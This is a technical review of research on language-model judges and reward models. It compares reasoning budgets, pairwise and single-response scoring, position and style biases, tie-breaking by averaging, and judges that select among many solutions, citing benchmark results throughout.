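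Thinking also used compute more efficiently than voting in these tests. On the Reasoning part, thinking raised the 4B model's score by 19 points at 2.45 times the computation, while three votes without thinking raised it by 0.7 points at three times the computation.

Thinking also made the judge less sensitive to irrelevant cues. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the two responses, the 4B model kept the same preference in 91.3% of cases with thinking and 83.4% without. When another model padded the worse response with extra words, the judge's consistency was 83.5% with thinking and 73.9% without.

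On Safety, giving the judge a rubric worked better than thinking for the two larger models. The rubric described, among other things, a correct refusal and an excessive one. With the rubric and no thinking, the 4B model scored 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for thinking without a rubric. The 1.7B model scored 84.5%, compared with 71.7%. The smallest model did worse with the rubric. Jayarao and colleagues argue that safety judgments depend on a specific policy, and a judge that doesn't know the policy can't work it out by thinking for longer.

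*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares the two modes in Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The gains from reasoning were largest in areas that require a lot of it. Larger models had less room to improve because they were already more accurate without it, and a frontier model may have very little room left on some tasks. In Subramanian's tests with long reference texts, reasoning raised GPT-5.6's accuracy by less than one point, though those tests depend heavily on how well a judge reads.

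### When longer reasoning makes a judge worse

Extra reasoning can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. *SLMJury* (2026) tests small models that grade a student model's answers, with a budget of either 10 or 8,192 tokens. With the larger budget, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 92.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus, a harder variant.

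Most of the additional errors were on answers with partly correct reasoning and a wrong result. The judge followed the student's steps, found them plausible and accepted the result. With a limit of 10 tokens, it could not work through the steps.

In the same study, Qwen3-4B improved from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, where the task is to decide what a pronoun refers to. *SLMJury* attributes the contrast to the difference in subject matter, but the two results also come from different models, and Qwen2.5-3B is older and not designed for long reasoning. RRM and the Qwen3 judges gained most on mathematics and programming, so long reasoning does not always hurt judges on mathematics.

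Models that solve problems show a similar limit, but at longer reasoning lengths. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gives two 32-billion-parameter models between 500 and 16,000 tokens to solve problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. Judges could peak at a different length, since checking an answer is a different task from finding one.

### Choosing what to reason about

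A judge can also waste its reasoning on criteria that don't affect the verdict. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that RRM spread its reasoning tokens thinly over many criteria on two parts of RM-Bench. They built a judge that works in two turns. In the first, it picks an average of 2.5 from nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in each response. In the second, it rereads the responses with those problems in mind and decides.

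The 14-billion-parameter judge in *Think Twice* averaged 84.2% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a benchmark of everyday tasks, compared with 81.7% for RRM-32B. The *Think Twice* judge also started from a newer base model and learned from different data, so the method may not explain the whole difference. The paper's comparisons between versions of its own judge are more informative. Without the second turn, the judge lost 3.7 points on RMB. When the second turn was only a prompt to evaluate the responses again, without the focus from the first turn, the judge scored up to 2.8 points lower than with the full method.

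Jiao and colleagues trained versions of the judge with one, two, three and four turns. Accuracy on all three benchmarks peaked at two turns and then declined. The researchers suspect that repeated checking leads the judge to flag errors that aren't there or drift from the question, but they didn't test this.

Even focused reasoning is slow. The 14-billion-parameter judge took 15.9 seconds per comparison on two H100 GPUs, while a 7-billion-parameter scalar model took 0.015 seconds. The scalar model was about 12 points less accurate on average.

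Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectRM*, instead trained a judge to recognize good reasoning. They collected pairs of analyses of the same two responses, one leading to the right verdict and one to the wrong one, and trained the judge to pick the better analysis as well as the better response. With the same total amount of training data, including these examples raised Qwen3-4B's average on RewardBench and RMB from 79.1 to 80.3, using a single judgment per pair of responses rather than a vote.

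The same skill can improve voting. The judge writes eight analyses, and the program selects the one in which the model's confidence in its least certain words was highest. The judge then compares the other seven with this one, and only those it considers better get a vote. When Qin and colleagues instead gave votes to the same number of randomly chosen analyses, the average fell from 81.9 to 80.9. The improvement is small for a procedure that takes roughly twice the computation of an ordinary eight-way vote.

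These experiments suggest that a judge needs enough tokens to work through a difficult pair, and that after that, the content of its reasoning matters more than the length. Think-RM's output shrank by almost half without losing accuracy, and a focused second turn helped, but a third made the results worse. The studies don't show how many tokens are enough for a given pair.

### Solving the problem before judging the answers

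When a question has a definite answer, a judge can solve it before reading the responses closely. But judges often fail to use what they can work out. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, measured how often a model judges a pair wrongly even though it can solve the problem itself. They call this the solve-to-judge gap:

$$P(\text{wrong verdict} \mid \text{correct solution})$$

A judge that guessed would have a gap of 50%. The models in the first experiment had gaps of 14.9% to 35.2%. When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, every model's judging accuracy rose to about 95%, so on these questions judges err mainly because they don't know the answer.

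In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. One response reached 10, but the other wrongly halved the x-coordinate, got (2, 2) and answered 4. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem correctly on its own, but as a judge it praised the second response's steps and picked that response.

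RRM has this weakness too. Of the problems it could solve, RRM-7B misjudged 12.3% on MATH and 39.0% on GPQA, and it averaged 25.6% across MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Its base model averaged 30.2%, so RRM's training lowered the average by only 4.6 points.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its own solution before judging. Half the reward was for a good solution and half for the right verdict. For questions without a definite answer, a separate scalar reward model assessed the solution.

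| Training reward | Solve-to-judge gap (%) | Judging accuracy on PPE questions with definite answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.3 | 56.7 |
| Solution only | 44.5 | 53.4 |
| Verdict only, as in RRM | 30.4 | 62.5 |
| Solution and verdict | 21.1 | 65.5 |

Rewarding only the solution made the judge worse, so practice at solving isn't enough. The judge also has to learn to use its solution when it evaluates the responses.

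RRM's training may have moved it in a different direction. Guo and colleagues counted certain words and phrases in the reasoning of RRM-32B and its base model. Words associated with reconsidering, such as "wait" and "verify", appeared in 63.3% of RRM's judgments and 52.8% of the base model's. Phrases such as "break this down" appeared in 8.4% of RRM's judgments and 16.9% of the base model's, which Guo and colleagues interpret as less direct work on the problem and more comparison of the answers. Word counts are crude evidence, though, because a judge can break a problem down without saying so.

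A judge that solves the problem itself needs to do so only once, however many responses it reads, which may weaken the case for a two-response limit. If solving a problem takes 3,000 tokens and checking each response takes 500, two responses take 4,000 tokens and four take 5,000, both well within RRM's output limit of 8,192. So on mathematics problems, where long reasoning often helps a lot, a third or fourth response may add few tokens. A judge choosing between essays has no solution to reuse and may have to discuss each one at length, but the evidence that long reasoning improves such judgments is weaker.

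## Why show two responses rather than one?

A judge that reads one response has more room to reason about it than a judge that reads two, so pairwise input is justified only if seeing the second response improves the verdict.

A single-response judge may not use its extra room. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained both kinds of judge with a maximum length of 4,096 tokens for inputs and outputs. During training, output length settled at about 500 tokens per pair for the pairwise judges and 300 to 400 per response for the single-response judge. The single-response judge wrote somewhat more about each response but stayed far below the limit.

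A judge also doesn't necessarily score better when it writes more. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge score single responses to 300 prompts, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction raised the average output from 6 tokens to 287, while accuracy fell from 39% to 35%. A drop of four points on 300 prompts could be chance, but the instruction showed no sign of helping.

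### What a second response adds

The most intuitive argument for pairs is that the contrast shows the judge where to look, as the one differing digit did in the earlier example about the minutes in a day. Consistent with this, *J1* found a larger gap between the scores of the better and worse responses when a judge read them together than when a judge scored them in separate calls. But a larger gap doesn't make the ranking more accurate.

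Like human labellers, a judge comparing pairs also does not need to keep a stable scale. The judge's strictness may change from one call to the next, but within a pairwise call it applies to both responses.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, measured how much separate scores vary. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, score the same responses four times on a scale from 0 to 10, writing new criteria each time. The variance was 1.42, or a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If one response deserves a point more than another, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a judge with this variance will rank the two wrongly about 28% of the time.

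The last argument for showing two responses is that pairwise verdicts are easy to check during training, but it is weaker than it looks because pair labels can train a single-response judge too. A label marking the better response is enough to check a pairwise verdict, and RRM's rewards of +1 or −1 were assigned this way. Checking a score of 7 in the same way requires a collection of reliable absolute ratings, which Hu and colleagues note are more expensive to obtain.

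### What a single response avoids

A judge that reads one response at a time can't favour a response for coming first or second. It also needs only one call per response. Eight responses take 8 calls, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the developer runs each pair in both orders. This difference matters most when the judge supplies rewards throughout another model's training.

Developers can also reuse scores from a single-response judge. If a ninth response arrives, the judge scores it once and a program compares the result with the eight stored scores. A pairwise judge has to read the new response alongside at least one of the old ones. But reusing scores requires a stable scale, which is hard for a single-response judge to keep.

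### Training both kinds of judge on the same pairs

*J1* is the best test of these arguments because it holds most other things equal. Whitehouse and colleagues trained all their judges with GRPO on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs, starting from Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. About 17,000 of the pairs answer requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. To get the worse response in each of these pairs, they had a language model alter the user's request and then answer the altered version. The other 5,000 pairs come from MATH, where the worse response is a solution with the wrong final answer.

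The researchers trained four variants:

| Variant | What the judge reads | What it outputs after reasoning | When it earns a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise with verdict | Two responses | The better response | The verdict is correct |
| Pairwise with scores | Two responses | A score for each | The better response has the higher score |
| Pairwise with scores and verdict | Two responses | A score for each, then the better response | The verdict is correct, whatever the scores |
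| Pointwise | One response | One score | The scores from two separate calls put the pair in the right order |

The pointwise judge learns from pair labels, but it sees only one response at a time. The training program splits each pair into two inputs, and the judge reasons about each response separately before giving it a score from 0 to 10, with an optional decimal place. The program then compares the two scores with the label. The judge receives the reward if the better response scored higher, for example 7.5 against 6, and 0 in every other case.

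Whitehouse and colleagues call this distant supervision because the label doesn't give the correct score for either response. When the scores are in the wrong order, the program can't determine whether the judge scored one response too low or the other too high. A pairwise judge gets a more direct signal because it reaches its verdict through a single piece of reasoning, and the label shows whether that verdict is correct.

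The judge also has something to compare with under the pointwise prompt. It must first describe an ideal response, with an example if possible, and then compare the real response with that ideal. If the judge can solve a mathematics problem, this ideal can provide much of the contrast that a second response would.

The training pairs may also have suited the pointwise judge, because a judge can detect that a response answers the wrong question or ends in the wrong number without comparing it with a better one. Comparison might have helped more with pairs of reasonable answers that had different strengths.

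### A reward for being right in both orders

To reduce position bias in the pairwise judge, the researchers put each pair into the training data in both orders and kept the two orders in the same batch. This allowed a stricter reward, given only if the judge picks the better response in both orders.

The stricter consistency reward removes an incentive to guess by position. A judge that always picks the first response is right in one of the two orders, so it gets half the available reward under the ordinary scheme, regardless of what the responses contain, but nothing under the consistency reward.

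At 8 billion parameters, training with both orders instead of one random order barely changed how often the verdict flipped on PPE Correctness, the part of PPE with checkable answers. The rate was 36.7% with one order and 36.8% with both, and the consistency reward lowered it to 28.7%. On JudgeBench, training with both orders cut the rate from 32.9% to 27.7%, and the consistency reward lowered it further, to 26.0%.

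### Which judge wins depends on the test

The table shows results in percent. "One order" is accuracy when the judge sees each pair in one random order. "Both orders" counts a pairwise judge as correct only if it is right whichever response comes first. For the pointwise judge, the two measures are the same, and a tie counts as a failure. The "undecided" columns show the share of verdicts that flipped with the order for a pairwise judge, and the share of pairs with equal scores for the pointwise judge.

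| Judge | PPE, one order | PPE, both orders | PPE, undecided | JudgeBench, both orders | JudgeBench, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, 8B | 59.2 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| Pairwise, 8B, consistency reward | 58.4 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| Pointwise, 8B | 53.8 | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |
| Pairwise, 70B | 72.9 | 61.2 | 21.9 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| Pointwise, 70B | 65.0 | 65.0 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 16.6 |

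On PPE, with each pair shown in only one order, the pairwise judge leads by 5.4 points at 8 billion parameters and 7.9 at 70 billion. Under the stricter test, the pointwise judge leads by 14.7 points at 8 billion and 3.8 at 70 billion. Giving the pairwise judge the consistency reward reduces the gap at 8 billion to 9.9 points. On JudgeBench, the pointwise judge is clearly ahead at 8 billion, and the two tie at 70 billion.

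Whitehouse and colleagues report that their best pairwise judge gives inconsistent verdicts up to 20% of the time, while their pointwise judge ties as little as 9% of the time. Those figures are roughly right, but the pairwise judge has 70 billion parameters and the pointwise judge has 8 billion. At equal size on PPE, the gap is wider for the small judges (at least 28.7% inconsistent against 9.4% tied) and narrower for the large ones (21.9% against 13.7%). It narrows with size because the larger pairwise judge is more consistent and the larger pointwise judge ties more often.

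Much of the reversal between the two tests comes from how they score flipped verdicts and ties. When a pairwise verdict flips with the order of the responses, it counts as correct half the time in a test that uses one random order, but a tie between pointwise scores never counts as correct. If ties were broken by a coin toss, the pointwise judge's PPE accuracy would rise to 58.5% at 8 billion parameters and about 71.9% at 70 billion, within about a point of the pairwise judge in one order.

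The stricter test gives no credit for ties or for verdicts that change when the responses are swapped, and the pairwise judge changes its verdict more often than the pointwise judge ties. On PPE, the pairwise judge's consistent verdicts are slightly more reliable than the pointwise judge's untied ones. For the small judges, about 62% of these verdicts are right, compared with 59% for pointwise. For the large judges, the figures are about 78% and 75%. On JudgeBench, the small pointwise judge is ahead on this measure too, while the large pairwise judge keeps its lead.

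So showing the judge a second response seems to make its firm verdicts slightly more accurate but less frequent. For a developer, it matters more that ties are easier to detect than flips. A tie is obvious from the scores, and the developer can break it at random or score the responses again. Detecting a flip requires a second call with the responses swapped. A developer who runs each pair once, as Guo and colleagues did when they tested RRM on PPE, doesn't know which verdicts depend on the order.

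### How large position bias is

Accuracy in one order can hide a strong position bias. Before training, the 8B Llama model changed its verdict on 44.1% of PPE Correctness pairs when the researchers swapped the responses, even though its accuracy was similar in the two orders (54.7% and 54.1%). If the better response comes first about half the time, a preference for the first position helps on half the pairs and hurts on the rest, so overall accuracy hardly changes.

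On JudgeBench, the same model scored 67.4% with the two responses in one order and 42.3% with them swapped. J1's training with both orders reduced this 25-point gap to 12 points in the 8B judge, and the 70B judge had a gap of 4 points.

A flip doesn't always mean that the judge favours a position. It may find two responses equally good, so that any small change in the prompt decides between them. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, separated a constant preference for one position from the rest of the verdict by adding two terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

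$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

Here $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the quality of the first and second responses, $x$ records a feature such as elaborate wording, $c$ is the judge's preference for that feature, and $\kappa$ is its preference for whichever response comes first. The verdicts were on answers built from known true and false statements, with every pair shown in both orders. For Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, $\kappa$ was 1.08, so given two responses of equal quality and style, it would pick the first about 75% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B had a milder preference for the first response, with a $\kappa$ of 0.35, and would pick it about 59% of the time. For Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, $\kappa$ was −1.30, and it would pick the first 21% of the time.

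These biases differ in direction, so a developer can't correct them with one rule for all judges. But position bias is comparatively easy to measure. Swapping the responses changes only their order, so any systematic change in the verdict must come from that.

### What reduces position bias

One of the two remedies mentioned earlier, running every pair in both orders, doubles the number of calls, and it leaves some pairs undecided if the developer accepts only verdicts that agree. The other, shuffling the order across repeated judgments, adds no calls if the developer already plans to take a vote. Neither method makes an individual verdict less biased.

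Training can reduce these flips, and so can a stronger base model. The consistency reward cut the 8B judge's flips on PPE by about a fifth, and moving from the ordinary 8B judge to the 70B one cut them by about two fifths. In the tests by Jayarao and colleagues described earlier, a small judge also kept its preference more often with thinking turned on.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate, however. EvalPlanner, an earlier 8B judge that learned from the same synthetic pairs with a different training method, flipped on only 25.7% of PPE pairs, fewer than any of the 8B pairwise J1 judges. But it got 37.3% right in both orders, compared with 43.9% for J1 with the consistency reward, so its consistent verdicts were wrong about as often as they were right.

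### Why separate scores tie

A judge that reads one response at a time has no position bias, but tied scores can do as much damage. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 on responses to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, then compared pairs of the same responses, with ties allowed. Landesberg checked both sets of judgments against reference scores the responses already had.

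| Method | Ties | Agreement with the reference where neither tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

Recovery is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a judge achieves. A judge that does no better than chance scores 0%, and one that always picks the better response scores 100%.

In 3,662 of the 7,000 pairs tested, the separate scores tied although the reference preferred one response. Pairwise comparison produced a decision in 97.9% of those cases and was right in 78.5%. Accuracy rose with the difference in quality, from 66.3% for the closest pairs to 94.1% for the furthest apart. So in many of the tied cases, the judge could tell the responses apart, but its separate scores did not reflect the difference.

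One reason for tied scores is that the judge used only about 20 of the 101 possible values. If a judge rounds to the nearest five, two responses it would otherwise score 81 and 82 both get 80. But the coarse scale can't be the whole explanation, because two unrelated scores spread evenly over 20 values would match only 5% of the time.

About 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, and only 26% was between responses to the same prompt. The scores mostly reflected which prompts had better responses overall, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to one prompt. Responses to the same prompt received only a few neighbouring scores and often tied.

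This also explains how a judge can look better than it is. Across 5,000 prompts with four responses each, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge recovered 21.0% of the possible gain when choosing the best of four.

### Averaging scores to break ties

One way to reduce ties is to ask for finer scores. The smaller version of J1's pointwise judge, which could score in tenths of a point, tied on only 9.4% of PPE pairs. But Hu and colleagues found in preliminary tests that scores in steps of 0.1 often had little basis in the judge's analysis, so they settled on half points.

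A developer can instead score each response several times and average the results. Two responses that both usually get 8 may average 7.9 and 8.2 over ten attempts. Landesberg found that at least two of the four responses tied for the top score on 99% of 500 sampled prompts. Averaging five scores per response reduced this to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two responses, and only when they were close, reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

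In *J1*, averaging the pointwise judge's scores also nearly erased the pairwise judge's lead. The table shows each judge's accuracy in percent with one attempt and with 32. The 32 attempts are combined by a vote over verdicts for the pairwise judge and by an average of scores for the pointwise judge. PPE Preference contains response pairs that people voted on.

| Judge | PPE Correctness, 1 → 32 | PPE Preference, 1 → 32 |
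|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, 8B | 59.2 → 61.9 | 60.3 → 60.6 |
| Pointwise, 8B | 53.8 → 60.7 | 54.9 → 60.1 |
| Pairwise, 70B | 72.9 → 73.7 | 66.3 → 67.0 |
| Pointwise, 70B | 65.0 → 74.8 | 50.6 → 65.1 |

With voting, the large pointwise judge gained 9.8 points on PPE Correctness and ended slightly ahead of the pairwise judge, which gained less than a point. The comparison isn't quite even, because scoring each of two responses 32 times takes 64 calls, while 32 pairwise verdicts take 32. Still, a single score leaves out much of the information the pointwise judge could give about a response, and some of the apparent benefit of showing a second response comes only from extracting that information.

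### When pairwise comparison lost

Landesberg also found a setting where pairwise comparison did worse than separate scores. The task was to choose the best of four responses, using either four separate scores or all six pairwise comparisons. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, separate scores recovered 26.2% of the possible gain, while comparisons recovered 12.3%. With GPT-5, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%. The comparisons used more than twice as many tokens in both cases.

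These tests had only 100 and 40 prompts. GPT-5's separate scores also recovered almost four times as much as on the main benchmark, so the small test is hard to compare with the large one. But the results were in the same direction for both judges, and they suggest that a format that does better on isolated pairs may not do better when the developer has to combine the verdicts. The 7,000 pairs also included 500 easy ones in which one response was deliberately unhelpful, and these raised the recovery figures.

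### Two responses in, scores out

Landesberg's experiment changed two things at once. The pairwise judge read two responses instead of one, and it named a winner instead of giving scores. J1's variants separate the effects of these changes.

At 8 billion parameters, the judge that read and scored one response at a time got 53.8% on PPE Correctness. The judges that read two responses, shown in one order, got 59.2% when they named the better one, 59.7% when they scored each, and 59.3% when they did both, so the form of the output hardly mattered there once the judge had read both responses. The differences between these three were also small on RewardBench. On FollowBenchEval, a test of detailed instructions, the judge that only named the better response did best, with 48.3% against 46.3% for the one that only gave scores and 41.0% for the one that did both.

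Results from Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek agree. They compared their scoring judge, which reads all the responses together and scores each, with a baseline that names the best one. The scoring judge averaged 69.9 over four benchmarks and the baseline 67.8, but the scoring judge also wrote its own principles before judging. Without them it averaged 67.5, so scoring alone gave no advantage over naming the best response.

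Developers can therefore show the judge two responses and still get scores. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that scores also indicate how strongly the judge prefers a response and help with ranking several of them. But a score from a pairwise input depends on the other response, so developers can't safely reuse it as they would a score from a pointwise judge.

### A fixed set of criteria for every response

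CE-RM is designed to make a single-response judge's scores more consistent. A judge that writes new criteria for each response may reward one essay for its detail and mark down the next for its length. CE-RM first writes criteria based on the query alone. It then assesses each response separately against those same criteria, giving a partial score for each criterion and a final score from 0 to 10.

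Hu and colleagues first tested the idea by prompting Qwen3-Max, a larger model, without training it. Fixed criteria beat scoring with no explicit criteria by 0.6 points on RewardBench (two responses per query), 3.1 on RewardBench 2 (four) and 3.2 on RM-Bench (six). Results with new criteria written for each response fell in between. The researchers conclude that fixed criteria help more as the number of responses grows, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and subject.

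They then trained a four-billion-parameter judge on about 5,700 pairs, again using only labels that say which response is better. The training program has the judge write four sets of criteria per query, and score both responses twice under each set. Suppose that under one set the better response gets 7.5 and 6, and the worse one gets 6.5 and 5. The program makes all four comparisons between them:

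- The 7.5 beats both of the worse response's scores, so the analysis behind it earns 1.
- The 6 beats only the 5, so that analysis earns 0.5.
- The analyses of the worse response earn 0.5 for the 6.5 and 1 for the 5, because lower scores are right there.
- The better response wins three of the four comparisons, so the criteria earn 0.75.

This is a finer signal than J1's, which gives both scores in a pair the same reward. It also rewards the criteria separately. Hu and colleagues consider shared criteria, written from the query alone, the most important part of the method.

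The training made the judge's scores much steadier. When it wrote new criteria on each attempt, the variance of its scores for the same response was 0.44, down from 1.42 before training. When it kept the same criteria, the variance was 0.18. Under the same assumptions as before, it would then put two responses a full point apart in the wrong order about 5% of the time, compared with 28% before training. Average accuracy on three benchmarks also rose from 72.8% to 81.1%, so the judge didn't reduce its variance just by giving everything a similar score.

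The table compares CE-RM-4B with RRM-32B. Hu and colleagues ran RRM themselves on the last three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | RRM-32B | CE-RM-4B, one score | CE-RM-4B, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91.2 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| RM-Bench | 82.8 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 67.9 | 69.7 | 75.0 |
| JudgeBench | 75.1 | 73.7 | 76.3 |

CE-RM, the smaller judge, trails RRM on three of the four when it scores each response once, but leads on three when four scores are averaged. It also benefits from a newer base model and examples written by Qwen3-Max, so we can't credit the result to its single-response format. Still, the result shows that a judge can come close to a pairwise judge eight times its size without ever seeing two responses together.

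### Learning from differences without reading pairs

J1's pointwise judge and CE-RM both learn from comparisons and then read one response at a time. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically when learning from differences helps. They compare two training methods, and in both the model scores each response separately, so their analysis doesn't address how many responses a judge should read.

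Suppose the training data contain a numeric reward for several responses to each prompt. The pointwise method fits those rewards directly. The pairwise method fits the differences between rewards for the same prompt. Lee and colleagues assume that the true reward $r$ for prompt $x$ and response $a$ has two parts:

$$r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)$$

The part $f$ depends on the response, and the model can learn it. The part $b$ shifts all responses to a prompt by the same amount and may be too irregular to learn. It disappears from a difference:

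$$r(x, a) - r(x, a') = f(x, a) - f(x, a')$$

If the responses to an easy prompt earn 9 and 8, and those to a hard prompt earn 4 and 3, the pointwise method has to account for the five-point gap between the prompts. The pairwise method compares responses to the same prompt, so the difference is 1 both times. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts, which suggests that such gaps can be large.

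When the model chooses from a finite set of possible reward functions, Lee and colleagues prove that the error caused by $b$ appears in their guarantee for the pointwise method but not in the one for the pairwise method. They also construct a case where the pointwise method keeps making bad choices while the pairwise method almost always finds the best one. For linear models, neither method is always better. Taking differences discards some of the information in the absolute rewards, which hurts when $b$ is small and the data contain few pairs of responses that differ in a useful way.

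Researchers tested linear scorers on responses from a small Llama model to 1,000 prompts, with rewards from three existing reward models. With at least 64 labelled responses per training prompt, the pairwise method selected better responses under all three. With 512, its average shortfall from the best available response was 10% to 24% smaller.

The theory doesn't cover judges that write out their reasoning, and it assumes squared-error training rather than GRPO. Still, it suggests that much of the benefit of comparison can come from the training signal. To get that benefit, a developer could train the judge on pairs and still show it one response at a time once training is done.

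### Comparison can amplify a bias

Comparing two responses draws attention to their differences, which may not be what matters. If both are correct, the most visible difference may be length or formatting. Jeong and colleagues argue in *The Comparative Trap* (2025) that pairwise comparison amplifies the biases of language-model judges. Landesberg, who cites their work, adds that the effect depends on the task and the prompt.

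A forced choice can make a judge's slight preference look like a strong one. A judge that scores responses in half points may give 8 to both a plain answer and an elaborate one with the same content. If it has to pick a winner and always breaks the tie in favor of elaborate wording, the elaborate answer wins every comparison. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate answer in 100% of pairs with equal content, and the formatted answer in 100% of pairs that differed in formatting. They didn't test separate scoring, so we don't know how much of this preference would remain with it. Obvious filler made the judge less likely to choose an answer.

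Swapping two responses can reveal position bias, but it doesn't reveal a bias toward elaborate answers because the wording stays the same. If elaborate answers keep winning, they may be better or the judge may be biased toward them, and Xu and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons can distinguish the two explanations. In their equation, raising the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount and lowering $c$, the bias toward such answers, by the same amount leaves every predicted verdict unchanged.

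A statistical correction therefore must assume something about how quality relates to style. When Xu and colleagues assumed that the two were unrelated, which was true of their constructed answers, Llama-3.1-8B's success at finding the best five of 30 answers rose from 50% to 82%. The same correction made results worse on SummEval and Nectar, existing datasets where the assumption fails. A developer can avoid the assumption by showing the judge plain and elaborate versions of the same content, or by checking the correction against a small set of answers with trusted labels.

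The problem mostly affected cheaper judges. Across fifteen models, the correction substantially helped five weaker but competent judges and made no difference to the frontier ones.

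## What changes when the judge sees three or more responses at once?

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek tested their judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, on the same queries with the responses shown in pairs and with all of them in a single input. The queries come from the best-of-N part of RMB, the benchmark of everyday tasks mentioned earlier. Each query has more than two responses, and the judge has to find the best one. The table shows how often it succeeded, in percent.

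| Part of RMB | Pairs | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 62.1 | 62.3 |
| Harmlessness | 57.5 | 57.0 |

The format changed the results by half a point at most, and Liu and colleagues conclude that their judge is not sensitive to the number of responses it reads.

The two columns use different criteria for success. For the pairs, the researchers paired the response already known to be best with each of the others, making n − 1 pairs for n responses. The judge succeeded only if it scored the best response higher in every pair. For the list, the judge scored all the responses in one output and succeeded if the best response got the highest score.

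Liu and colleagues call the list the harder format, but pairwise scoring is somewhat stricter. With four responses, a judge that is right in 80% of comparisons, with independent errors, would correctly prefer the best response to all three others only 51% of the time. Errors on the same query are probably related, so the real figure would be higher. Still, the judge scores the best response again in every pair, and one unlucky score is enough to fail the query. Similar totals for the two formats could therefore hide a small loss of accuracy from reading the whole list.

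DeepSeek-GRM's training data also included lists of responses, along with single responses and pairs. In GRPO, it received a reward of +1 whenever it gave the highest score to the best of two or more responses. RRM was trained only on pairs, so it might perform less well on lists.

The larger difference from RRM is that DeepSeek-GRM writes critiques and doesn't reason at length. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, a long-reasoning model, as a judge on 300 RewardBench items, where it wrote far more than DeepSeek-GRM. It scored 95.6% on Reasoning but only 73.3% on Safety, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 83.8% and 88.0% on the full set. RMB's questions about helpfulness and harmlessness are probably closer to the Safety items, so the RMB experiment tested lists where room for reasoning matters least.

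### A long-reasoning judge reading up to 16 solutions

In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA ran a test much closer to the conditions that Guo and colleagues had in mind. They used QwQ-32B, which reasons at length, to choose among its own solutions to 256 competition mathematics problems. For each problem, it had to pick one of 64 solutions. It read 2, 4, 8 or 16 per call, and the winners advanced to another round until one remained.

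The table shows how often the chosen solution had the right answer. The last column shows the result when the researchers ran the whole procedure eight times and took a vote.

| Solutions per call | Calls | Rounds | Accuracy, one run (%) | Accuracy, eight runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 6 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 21 | 3 | 72.6 | 73.0 |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| 16 | 5 | 2 | 72.1 | 73.4 |

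One problem is worth about 0.4 points, so these differences amount to one or two problems. A larger effect was possible, because at least one of the 64 solutions was right for 85.2% of the problems, while a randomly chosen solution was right 60.0% of the time and the most common answer was right 68.4% of the time.

The judge was as accurate with 16 solutions at once as with two, despite having much less room for each one. QwQ-32B's window of 40,960 tokens holds both input and output. To save space, the judge read summaries of the solutions, since early experiments had shown no significant benefit from the full reasoning. If each summary took 1,000 tokens, 16 of them would leave about 25,000 tokens for output, or roughly 1,560 per solution. Two summaries would leave almost 39,000, or more than 19,000 per solution. The 32,000-token output cap in the paper's main results would lower that to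 16,000, still about ten times the room per solution.

The instructions suggest how the judge could manage with so little. It was told to first group the solutions by final answer, then look for contradictions between the answers, and discard solutions with clear errors before examining the rest. Sixteen solutions may contain only three different answers, and solutions that share an answer need little separate discussion, but essays can't be grouped this way.

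Toshniwal and colleagues didn't report how long QwQ's reasoning was, so we can't tell whether it ever came near the limit. If it usually wrote 5,000 tokens, the tighter limit would have had no effect. Total output also differed, because choosing by pairs took 63 calls and choosing by groups of 16 took five. The additional calls didn't improve accuracy, which makes the result worse for pairs.

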